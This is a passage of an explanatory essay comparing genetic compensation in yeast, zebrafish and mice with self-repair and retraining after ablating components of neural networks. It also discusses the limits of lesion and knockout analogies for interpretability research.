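### Rerouting without a dedicated backup

Cells make many substances through chains of chemical reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme. In a simplified model, such a chain behaves like an electric circuit. Each step has a resistance $R_i$, which is lower when the cell has more of the enzyme, and the flow through the chain is

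$$J = \frac{V}{\sum_i R_i}$$

where $V$ is the overall driving force. Suppose that a chain has ten steps with a resistance of 1 each. Halving the amount of one enzyme doubles that step's resistance, so the total rises from 10 to 11 and the flow falls by only 9%. Henrik Kacser and James Burns used this kind of argument in 1981 to explain why losing one of an organism's two copies of a gene often has little effect.

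The argument doesn't cover a complete deletion. Without any enzyme, the resistance is infinite and the flow stops, unless there is another route. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* compares alternative pathways to parallel electric circuits. Suppose that nine of the steps have no alternative, but that the tenth has a main route with a resistance of 1 and a side route with a resistance of 4. Together the two routes have a resistance of 0.8:

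$$\text{intact: } \frac{V}{9 + 0.8} = \frac{V}{9.8}, \qquad \text{main route deleted: } \frac{V}{9 + 4} = \frac{V}{13}$$

The chain keeps about 75% of its flow. Material builds up in front of the missing step and pushes almost four times as much as before through the side route, even though the cell hasn't made any more of that route's enzyme. In 2005 Andreas Wagner contrasted this kind of distributed robustness with redundancy, in which several parts have the same function.

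Alternative routes may have evolved because they help organisms cope with a changing environment, with robustness to mutations as a side effect. Lehner (2010) found in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* that genes that protect yeast against environmental changes or random fluctuations also buffer the effects of mutations about equally well.

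### Making more of a related protein

Some duplicate genes become more active after their partner is deleted. *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion* (DeLuna, Springer and colleagues, 2010) found that yeast cells raised the protein level of the remaining duplicate only in growth conditions where they needed its activity to survive. An experiment that measured protein levels only in other conditions would miss this response.

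An increase can also happen because the missing protein normally suppresses its relative. In mice, the protein Rpl22 binds to the RNA of its duplicate, *Rpl22l1*, and destabilizes it, so losing Rpl22 allows *Rpl22l1* to increase. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (2025), a study of cancer, gives this example and concludes that cells compensate both by changing how much RNA they make and by changing what happens after the RNA is made.

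Yeast may compensate for a deleted gene by gaining an extra copy of a whole chromosome. *The proteomic landscape of genome-wide genetic perturbations* describes this in strains that lack one gene for a ribosomal protein. Such compensation explained 17 of the 18 cases of abnormal chromosome number among the ribosomal deletions. For example, strains without *RPL16B* gained a copy of the chromosome that carries its duplicate, *RPL16A*, and had 2.15 times the normal amount of the duplicate's protein. The growth of such a strain therefore reflects the extra chromosome as well as the deletion.

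### Genes that matter only in other conditions

A deletion may also have no visible effect because the cell wasn't using the gene. Deleting a gene for digesting a particular sugar makes no difference when that sugar is absent, so nothing has to compensate for the loss.

Researchers can test this because a collection of yeast strains, each lacking one gene, has been available since 2002. They expose the strains to many chemicals and compare each strain's growth with that of normal yeast. After more than a thousand such experiments, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported in 2008 that about 97% of gene deletions affected growth in at least one condition.

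This shows that nearly all yeast genes have some use, but not that compensation is rare. A gene can have a backup in one condition and a unique role in another, as the duplicates that DeLuna and colleagues studied suggest. The exact percentage depends on how strictly researchers define an effect, since a strain tested hundreds of times will sometimes grow poorly by chance.

### Healthy mutants with a missing zebrafish protein

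Researchers can reduce a gene's activity in two ways. A *knockout* permanently changes the DNA so that the gene no longer produces a working protein. A *knockdown* leaves the DNA intact but interferes with the gene's messenger RNA, the copy the cell uses to make the protein. The two methods often give different results.

*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis et al., 2015) studies compensation in zebrafish with mutations in *egfl7*, a gene active in the cells that line blood vessels. Earlier knockdowns of the gene had caused severe blood vessel defects, but mice with a mutated version had no obvious problems.

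Rossi and colleagues deleted four letters of the gene's DNA, which scrambled the instructions after that point and shortened the protein from 277 amino acids to 77. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages. The mutants otherwise looked normal and grew into fertile adults. For the knockdown, they injected embryos with a *morpholino*, a short synthetic molecule that binds to the RNA and stops the cell from making protein from it. This reduced Egfl7 protein by about 80% and caused severe defects.

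Removing most of the protein thus did more harm than a mutation that probably removed all its function. Toxicity of the morpholino might have explained this. To check, Rossi and colleagues injected it into the offspring of parents that each had one normal and one mutated copy of *egfl7*, then genotyped the embryos that developed defects. If the morpholino caused defects through a side effect unrelated to *egfl7*, these embryos should have had the same mix of genotypes as the offspring overall.

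| Normal copies of *egfl7* | Expected share | Embryos with defects, 1 ng | Embryos with defects, 0.5 ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| One | 50% | 12 of 32 (38%) | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| None | 25% | 3 of 32 (9%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |

Embryos without a normal copy of the gene were much less sensitive to the morpholino. Of ten embryos that looked healthy after the lower dose, eight had no normal copy. The higher dose in the table didn't activate *p53*, a gene that often responds to toxic morpholinos, although doses of 2 and 4 ng did.

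A second kind of knockdown supported this result. CRISPR interference, which prevents the cell from copying the gene into RNA, reduced *egfl7* RNA by about 60% and also caused vascular defects.

Rossi and colleagues next compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutants and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a differed significantly, and the mutants had more than five times as much of it. Emilins share an important section with Egfl7. RNA from three emilin genes increased in the mutants but not after either kind of knockdown. Injecting emilin RNA along with the morpholino prevented circulation defects in a significant proportion of embryos. The extra emilins therefore probably protected the mutants, though Rossi and colleagues expect that other genes also helped.

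Another gene, *vegfaa*, showed a similar response. Mutants made more RNA from its duplicate, *vegfab*. Blocking the function of the Vegfaa protein in normal embryos didn't cause this increase, so something other than the loss of the protein's function had to trigger it.

### Decay of the mutant RNA as the trigger

Cells destroy many faulty RNAs. For instance, if a mutation puts a stop signal too early in an RNA, a process called *nonsense-mediated decay* can break the RNA down. *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis et al., 2019) showed that this breakdown can increase the activity of genes with similar sequences, a response called *transcriptional adaptation*.

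El-Brolosy and colleagues tested three possible triggers in zebrafish and mouse cells:

1. *The missing protein.* Giving mutants normal RNA, from which they could make the protein, didn't stop the response.
2. *The change in the DNA.* Some mutations created an early stop signal but barely reduced the amount of RNA, and these produced no response.
3. *The decay of the RNA.* Disabling Upf1, a protein needed for nonsense-mediated decay, preserved more of the mutant RNA and abolished the response in zebrafish. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap, and so decayed quickly, triggered the response without any mutation. The same RNA had no effect when the experimenters made it resistant to decay.

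This suggests a way to avoid the compensation. If an experimenter deletes the whole gene, or the promoter where the cell starts copying it, there is no mutant RNA to decay. Zebrafish without the whole *egfl7* gene had pronounced vascular defects. The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What happens to *egfl7* RNA | Emilin genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mutation | The cell makes it, then degrades much of it | More active | Mostly normal |
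| Morpholino | The cell makes it but can't use it | Unchanged | Severe defects |
| CRISPR interference | The cell makes less of it | Unchanged | Severe defects |
| Whole-gene deletion | The cell makes none | Slightly more active | Pronounced defects |

The slight increase after the whole-gene deletion suggests that RNA decay isn't the only cause of the emilin response.

Deleting a gene completely can reveal functions in other cases too. *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning* (2025) describes zebrafish that already lacked a related gene cluster. A small mutation in *hoxb5b* left their pectoral fins in place, but deleting the entire gene left some embryos with no pectoral fins and others with short ones. The effect was inconsistent. Of 120 embryos, 3 lacked the fins, compared with the 7 or 8 expected if every embryo missing both the cluster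 and *hoxb5b* had been affected.

A large deletion doesn't always prevent RNA production. *A genetic modifier links integrin α5 to the phenotypic variation* (2025) removed the nearby promoter and the first 17 coding segments of *fn1a* to avoid transcriptional adaptation, but still detected low levels of RNA from the rest of the gene.

### Are the mutants compensating, or are the knockdowns toxic?

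A simpler possible explanation for the disagreement between knockouts and knockdowns is that knockdowns do damage unrelated to the gene. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse Genetic Screening Reveals Poor Correlation between Morpholino-Induced and Mutant Phenotypes*, mutated more than 20 zebrafish genes and found that only a small proportion of the mutations caused defects in embryos. Morpholino knockdowns had produced defects for many genes whose mutants later looked healthy.

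A morpholino's toxic effects can be hard to recognize. The gene *klf2a* is more active when blood flows normally. If a morpholino weakened circulation through a side effect, *klf2a* activity would fall, and the resulting defects could look like effects of losing the gene. *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* raises this possibility after finding that *klf2a* mutants were healthy and fertile.

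Three tests can help to distinguish the explanations:

| Test | If the knockdown is toxic | If the mutant compensates through RNA decay |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the knockdown to mutants | They develop the same defects | They develop fewer defects |
| Delete the whole gene | The animals stay healthy | Defects appear |
| Measure related genes in mutants | No increase is necessary | Some become more active |

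If extra emilins strengthen blood vessels in general, they could also protect *egfl7* mutants from a toxic side effect of the morpholino on those vessels, which weakens the knockdown test. The defects in zebrafish missing the whole *egfl7* gene are important evidence because they appeared without any morpholino.

For other genes, the evidence is contrary or incomplete. *chsy1* mutants are viable and fertile, although the morpholino had caused severe defects. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* found no increase in the related genes it measured, so transcriptional adaptation among those genes can't explain the difference. By contrast, *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports that *tmem33* mutants resisted the morpholino, much as *egfl7* mutants did.

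A 2024 review, *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, concludes that the disagreements often come from toxicity and sometimes from compensation. It adds that compensation can depend on age, appearing in older fish but not in younger ones with the same mutation. Neither a healthy mutant nor a damaged knockdown embryo is enough to establish what a gene does.

### How RNA decay activates another gene

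RNA decay happens mostly outside the cell nucleus, but the genes that respond to it are inside. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the decay affects these genes. It uses mouse cells with a mutation in the gene *Actg1*, where decay of the *Actg1* RNA increases the activity of a related gene, *Actg2*.

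Researchers disabled genes across the whole genome and measured how this affected *Actg2*. Among RNA-binding proteins, losing ILF3 had the largest effect. Without it, *Actg2* became less active but the mutant *Actg1* RNA still decayed, so ILF3 must act after the decay.

El-Brolosy and colleagues also tested overlapping pieces of the *Actg1* RNA to find out which part triggers the response. The active pieces shared a 75-letter stretch that activated *Actg2* by itself. Removing this stretch from the mutant gene greatly weakened the response. The stretch contains 20 consecutive letters that match *Actg2* exactly, and changing a few of them eliminated its effect.

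They propose the following sequence of events:

1. The cell breaks down the mutant RNA, and ILF3 binds to some of the fragments.
2. ILF3 and the fragments enter the nucleus.
3. The fragments pair with *antisense RNA*, which the cell copies from the opposite strand of DNA at the related gene.
4. ILF3 brings in other proteins that increase the copying of the related gene.

Artificially attaching ILF3 to antisense RNA from *Actg2* activated the gene without any mutation, which supports the last step. But destroying some of this antisense RNA also activated *Actg2*, even in cells without ILF3. The fragments may therefore work partly by interfering with antisense RNA that normally represses the gene.

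To see how common the response is, they disabled 84 genes in human cells in two ways: by introducing mutations, which should trigger RNA decay, and by preventing RNA production. In 754 gene pairs, mutating one gene activated the other clearly more than preventing the first gene's RNA production did. The reverse was true in 2,559 pairs, so a difference between the methods is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that the activated gene became less active without ILF3 in most of the 754 candidate pairs, and that all five candidates chosen for closer testing were confirmed.

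The exact trigger of the response is still under debate. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025) reports that disabling Upf1 blocks the response at least partly in zebrafish, worms, and mouse and human cells. In mutants of two other zebrafish genes, *capn3a* and *nid1a*, however, the response persisted without Upf1 and required a different decay protein, Upf3a.

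Transcriptional adaptation also doesn't guarantee compensation. It tends to activate genes with similar sequences, which help only if their proteins can do what the missing protein did. The response in yeast that depends on whether the cell needs the protein is different in this respect.

Transcriptional adaptation can't explain why yeast tolerates so many deletions. Each strain in the yeast collection lacks the whole coding part of a gene, so it has no mutant RNA from that gene to degrade. The response may be absent even when yeast does have faulty RNA. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) examined natural mutations in wild yeast and found signs of RNA decay but no activation of related genes.

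### Synthetic lethality

Geneticists can reveal backups by deleting two genes together, much as researchers jointly ablate components of a neural network. Two deletions are *synthetically lethal* if cells survive either one alone but die from both. If a cancer cell has lost one gene of such a pair, a drug that blocks the other may kill the cell and spare healthy ones.

Less extreme combinations are informative too, but they require a prediction of how well the double mutant should grow. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, multiplied the fitness of the two single mutants. Fitness here is growth relative to normal yeast, which has a value of 1. The difference between the measured fitness $f_{ij}$ and the prediction is the interaction score:

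$$\varepsilon_{ij} = f_{ij} - f_i f_j$$

If one mutant has a fitness of 0.8 and the other 0.7, the predicted fitness of the double mutant is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

| Measured fitness | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.46 | Strong negative interaction, probably synthetic lethality |
| 0.40 | −0.16 | Negative interaction |
| 0.56 | 0 | No interaction |
| 0.70 | 0.14 | Positive interaction |

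In the last row, the double mutant grows as well as the weaker single mutant. This can happen when both proteins belong to the same molecular machine, because once one deletion has disabled the machine, the other does no further harm.

Whether an interaction between two mutations counts as negative or positive depends on the rule used to predict the double mutant's fitness. If both single mutants have a fitness of 0.5, multiplying the two values predicts 0.25, whereas adding the two losses predicts 0. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.1 falls below the first prediction, which makes the interaction negative, but above the second, which makes it positive.

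#### The yeast interaction map

Costanzo and colleagues used an automated system to cross yeast mutants and measure the size of the resulting colonies. They made about 23 million double mutants, covering around 90% of yeast genes. For essential genes, which yeast can't survive without, they used versions that work only partially at the test temperature. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions of each kind as nonessential genes.

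Only about 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes, or roughly one in a thousand of the pairs tested, were synthetically lethal. This is an estimate, because the supplement to *A global genetic interaction network* counts most pairs with a score below −0.35 as synthetically lethal. The cutoff can miss lethal pairs, since if the single mutants have fitnesses of 0.5 and 0.6, the score can't fall below −0.30 even if every double mutant dies. It can also include pairs whose double mutant survives. For example, two mutants with a fitness of 0.95 get a score of −0.40 if their double mutant grows at half the normal rate.

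A negative interaction doesn't prove that one gene is a backup for the other, although negative interactions mostly connected genes with related functions, as one would expect if they can replace each other. Among pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same complex, 63% had a negative interaction. These proteins usually work together, and Costanzo and colleagues attribute this result to the cell's limited ability to tolerate several defects in one essential complex. Complete deletions of two nonessential genes are better evidence of backup, because each deletion alone shows that the cell can survive without that gene.

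The map also misses some redundancy. About a fifth of the genes had few interactions, and some of these may matter only in other growth conditions. Genes for one large family of transport proteins had fewer interactions than usual, which Costanzo and colleagues attribute to extensive buffering within the family. If three genes can each do the same job, deleting any two leaves the third to do it, so single and double deletions don't reveal what the genes do.

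## Where do the comparisons with lesions and gene knockouts hold?

Researchers who ablate neural networks often borrow terms from biology. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) argues that a method that proved valuable for studying brains is worth trying on artificial networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation as the counterpart of a lesion study. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls removing an attention head "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment".

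All of these experiments disable a part and look at what is lost. They differ in what can happen between the intervention and the measurement.

| | Network ablation | Sudden silencing of a brain region | Lasting brain lesion | Gene knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When compensation appears | Within one run | Within a fraction of a second or later | Over hours to months | At once, or after cells adjust |
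| What changes | Activations | Mainly neural activity | Activity, excitability and connections | Chemical flows, gene activity, sometimes chromosomes |
| Possible triggers | Altered input to later components | Missing or abnormal input | Missing input, injury, practice | Missing function, or decay of faulty RNA |
| Does similar damage occur naturally? | Not in normal use | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Grading | Exact | Approximate, by drug dose or light | By lesion size | By partial knockdown |
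| Blocking the response | Possible for any component | Possible for some regions | Possible for some regions | Possible for some genes |

### Ablation is closest to sudden silencing

An ablation changes a network's activations but not its weights, so any compensation has to happen through existing connections within one forward pass, the single run from input to prediction. An old lesion or a stable knockout gives the system time to relearn, grow new connections or make more of another protein. The closest biological cases are therefore fast ones, such as the monkeys whose bias faded within a few tenths of a second when light suppressed part of area MT.

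Suddenly silencing a brain region or ablating a network component can make that part look more important than it is. Silencing the songbird region Nif destroyed the bird's song because the next region lost its usual input, even though the bird could sing that song without Nif. Ablation can cause the same error by putting a network in an off-distribution state. The songbirds recovered within days, but an ablated network has no process that returns later layers to their usual activity, so repeating the run gives the same result.

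Interpretability researchers can change the replacement value instead of waiting. In the earlier example of a neuron that stops firing without Nif, a constant input of the same size would keep it firing without any signal from Nif. Mean ablation similarly gives later components in a network their average input without the signal. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B resemble a permissive brain region because the model needs them only at their average values.

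### Retraining after removal

Further training is the network counterpart of recovery through practice. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text. They then zeroed the weights of the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. Much of the lost function had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had responded to similar words before.

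Other abilities are harder to restore. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models and trained what was left on answers generated by the intact models. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require writing out a solution.

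Training all the remaining weights specifically on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised Llama's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original 79.3%. Part of the problem is basic arithmetic, since removing even one layer near the middle of Llama made it worse at predicting the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used retraining to imitate rehabilitation from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The model they used, OLMoE, has 64 small subnetworks called experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. They randomized the weights of the experts that mattered most for grammar or meaning, then trained only the undamaged experts on everyday dialogues.

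The last column of the table shows how much of the lost performance came back.

| Model and damage | Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, half of neurons | Labelling names (F1, two passes) | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layers removed | GSM8K | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers removed | GSM8K | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 65% |
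| OLMoE, grammar experts | Grammatical judgments | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| OLMoE, meaning experts | Similarity of sentences (correlation) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% |

These percentages depend on the amount of damage and training, so they don't rank the abilities by how replaceable they are. They also reflect what the remaining parts can learn, which may differ from what those parts did before the damage. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with monkeys that practise for thousands of trials after a lesion. Experimenters can easily avoid this difficulty in a network by testing the damaged model before any retraining.

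Retraining experiments also need a control in which the intact model gets the same training. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) includes this control. After 50% pruning, 200 training steps lowered the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 921 to 24. The same kind of training had no measurable effect on unpruned models, so the improvement was recovery from the damage. When the OLMoE experiment used training data of the same kind as the tests, the damaged models did better than the intact one, reaching 98.9% on grammar. The intact model did not get that training, so much of the gain probably came from learning the tests.

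#### Training a new network without the missing information

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) presents ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method for testing claims about which pixels an image classifier relies on. ROAR replaces those pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch and measures how well it performs.

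Replacing a random 90% of the pixels lowered an existing network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held enough information to avoid most of that drop. Much of the drop could have occurred because the altered images looked unfamiliar to the old network, but the new networks may also have learned to use pixels that the old one ignored.

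ROAR removes parts of the input, not components of the network. Still, a network trained without a part resembles an animal that develops without a gene more closely than an ablated network does. The equivalent experiment for an attention head would be to train a model without that head. This would show whether training can find another solution, but not what the head does in a model that has it.

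Hooker and colleagues also point out that, in ROAR, accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set is removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a map of important pixels could get a better ROAR score after processing that added no information about the model. Blurry maps also tended to score well. A better score therefore doesn't prove that a map describes the network more accurately.

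### Double mutants and joint ablations ask the same question

Geneticists who delete two genes and researchers who ablate two components both want to know whether losing one part changes the effect of losing the other. Their formulas look different because yeast geneticists multiply the fitness of the single mutants, while the interaction term for ablations adds drops in the logit difference. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with the mutational effects* (2013) points out that taking logarithms turns the multiplicative rule into an additive one:

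$$f_{AB} = f_A f_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log f_{AB} = \log f_A + \log f_B$$

A logit difference is already the logarithm of the odds, so adding drops in it is the same as multiplying changes in the odds. The published ablations of GPT-2 small's name movers and backup heads can be rewritten as a double-mutant experiment, with the intact model's odds set to 1:

| Ablated heads | Drop in logit difference | Relative odds |
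|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Backup heads | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Both, as predicted | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Both, as measured | 1.30 | 0.27 |

The genetic interaction score would be $0.27 - 0.56 = -0.29$, whereas the interaction term for the same ablations was $+0.72$. The signs differ because the genetic score measures what survives and the interaction term measures what is lost.

Verbal labels can be just as confusing. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines a model of gene activity in individual cells. Ablating two related features together always affected later features less than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper calls redundancy. But redundancy in the OR gate makes the joint effect *larger* than the sum, while an AND gate makes it smaller.

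Towlson and Barabási write in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) that neuroscience has no systematic equivalent of the yeast interaction map. They point to an early experiment in which the worm *C. elegans* could still crawl backwards after losing either of two classes of neurons, AVA or AVD, but not after losing both. To look for more such cases, they used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate how many muscles the worm could control independently after losing any two of 279 neurons. For 57 of the 38,781 pairs, losing both neurons reduced this number even though losing either one alone did not. These are predictions from the wiring, and most still need testing in living worms.

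### Rerouted chemical flow behaves like a counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair comes from couplings that were there before the ablation. Passive rerouting in a cell's metabolism works in the same way. Take the earlier example of a chain with nine ordinary steps, each with a resistance of 1, and a tenth step with a main route and a side route of resistance 4. Let $m$ be the flow through the main route and $s$ the flow through the side route. The driving force $V$ has to push both flows through the nine steps and $s$ through the side route:

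$$V = 9(m + s) + 4s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{V}{13} - \frac{9}{13}\,m$$

This is a straight line with a negative slope, the same form Ahmad and colleagues found for counterweights. The slope is the same whether the main route is intact, half blocked or missing. Deleting the main enzyme sets $m$ to 0 and raises the side flow to $V/13$, but nothing in the cell has to detect the deletion.

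Some genetic compensation requires the cell to do something new. In transcriptional adaptation, the cell makes more of a related gene's product, whereas an ablated network can only use its existing weights. But the genetic response depends on how the experimenter disabled the gene, and a network's response can similarly depend on the replacement value, as in Redwood Research's dropout example.

#### Could selection or training have favoured compensation?

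Organisms inherit broken genes and survive brain injuries, so natural selection can act directly on how well they cope. A language model's components don't fail in normal use. McGrath and colleagues therefore draw on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour for their idea of natural dropout during training. Those questions separate what a trait is useful for from how it develops.

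Yeast could compensate for a lost gene as a side effect of coping with a changing environment, and a network could compensate for an ablated component as a side effect of iterative inference. Compensation after damage is therefore weak evidence that selection or training favoured a backup.

### What only a network experiment can do

A researcher can run one sentence through the same network with and without an ablation, and any difference between the runs comes from the ablation. Biologists have to compare different animals, or different moments in one animal's life. Fetsch and colleagues switched their light on in a random half of trials so that the trials with and without it would be comparable, but they couldn't repeat a single trial with only the light changed.

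Because a network can be rerun exactly, researchers can also freeze every later component and measure the direct effect of an ablation. Biologists can block some responses to a knockout. For example, researchers disabled the protein ILF3 to stop transcriptional adaptation, but this may also disturb the protein's other functions. Network experiments can also remove only part of a component's influence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a *pattern-preserving* ablation, which removes a head's contribution to what later heads output but keeps its influence on where they attend.

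Researchers can also try any combination of components but have made little use of this. Yeast geneticists have made more than 2,000 times as many double mutants as GPT-2 small has pairs of attention heads.

McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties of causal analysis in neural networks as almost the opposite of those elsewhere, because researchers know every connection but the individual parts have no obvious meaning. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, conclude that better recording tools won't be enough to explain brains, since complete access hasn't been enough to explain artificial networks.

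### What network studies can learn from biology

Biologists found that nearly all yeast genes have some use by testing the same gene deletions in many conditions. A language model's layers can also matter in some conditions and not in others. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that removing block 14 of the OLMo model lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset. In Mistral, removing block 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on the programming one. An ablation study of a single task, such as IOI, can't show that a component is unimportant in general.

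Geneticists also disable a gene in several ways, because each method has its own side effects. Some network studies now do something similar. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests attention heads that seem to encode which genes regulate which. Switching these heads off didn't worsen the model's predictions, and neither did making them attend equally to everything. Because the two methods have different side effects, their agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artefact. Ahmad and colleagues also applied a learned perturbation unrelated to their usual intervention, and the same later directions responded.

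Another control from genetics is to apply a knockdown to mutants that already lack the gene. Makelov and colleagues did something similar when they tested direction patching in an MLP block with random weights. Both tests show whether an effect remains when its supposed cause is absent.

Animal studies normally include several individuals, whereas many network studies examine one trained model. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) used activations to pick out an unusually prominent row of weights in each of 22 models of text or DNA, then set that row to zero. The effect varied widely between models, from a 0.8% decrease in loss (prediction error) to a 699% increase. These models differ in design and training data, so they are more like different species than individuals of the same species. Training the same design several times from different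 random starting weights would be closer to testing several animals.

### Similar symptoms can have different causes

The comparison with lesions seems strongest when damaged networks make the same mistakes as patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares the picture-naming errors of stroke survivors with those of a damaged language model that can process images. Different kinds of damage reproduced different patterns of errors, including the complete error profiles of some individual patients. However, the model produced formal paraphasias (real words that sound like the right one) much less often than the patients most prone to them. Matching errors can suggest hypotheses about a patient's brain, but the model and the brain may make the same errors for different reasons.

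Real injuries also rarely resemble a clean ablation. Damaged brain tissue often stays active, which *Bridging Brains and Models* gives as a reason for using random weights instead of zeros. Random weights may be more realistic, but their output can also give later layers misleading input, so the resulting deficits may partly result from spoofing.

*Built to Last* (2018) compares complete ablation with a more realistic model of damaged nerve fibres in a simulation of a moth's sense of smell. The effects of one predicted those of the other among the roughly 30,000 receptor neurons, which are largely interchangeable, but not in the next stage, which has only about 60 specialized units. The paper concludes that ablation is a poor substitute for injury in small, specialized populations. Barrett and colleagues warn more broadly that artificial networks and brains learn differently and work under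 different constraints, so a method that reveals how one works may not suit the other.
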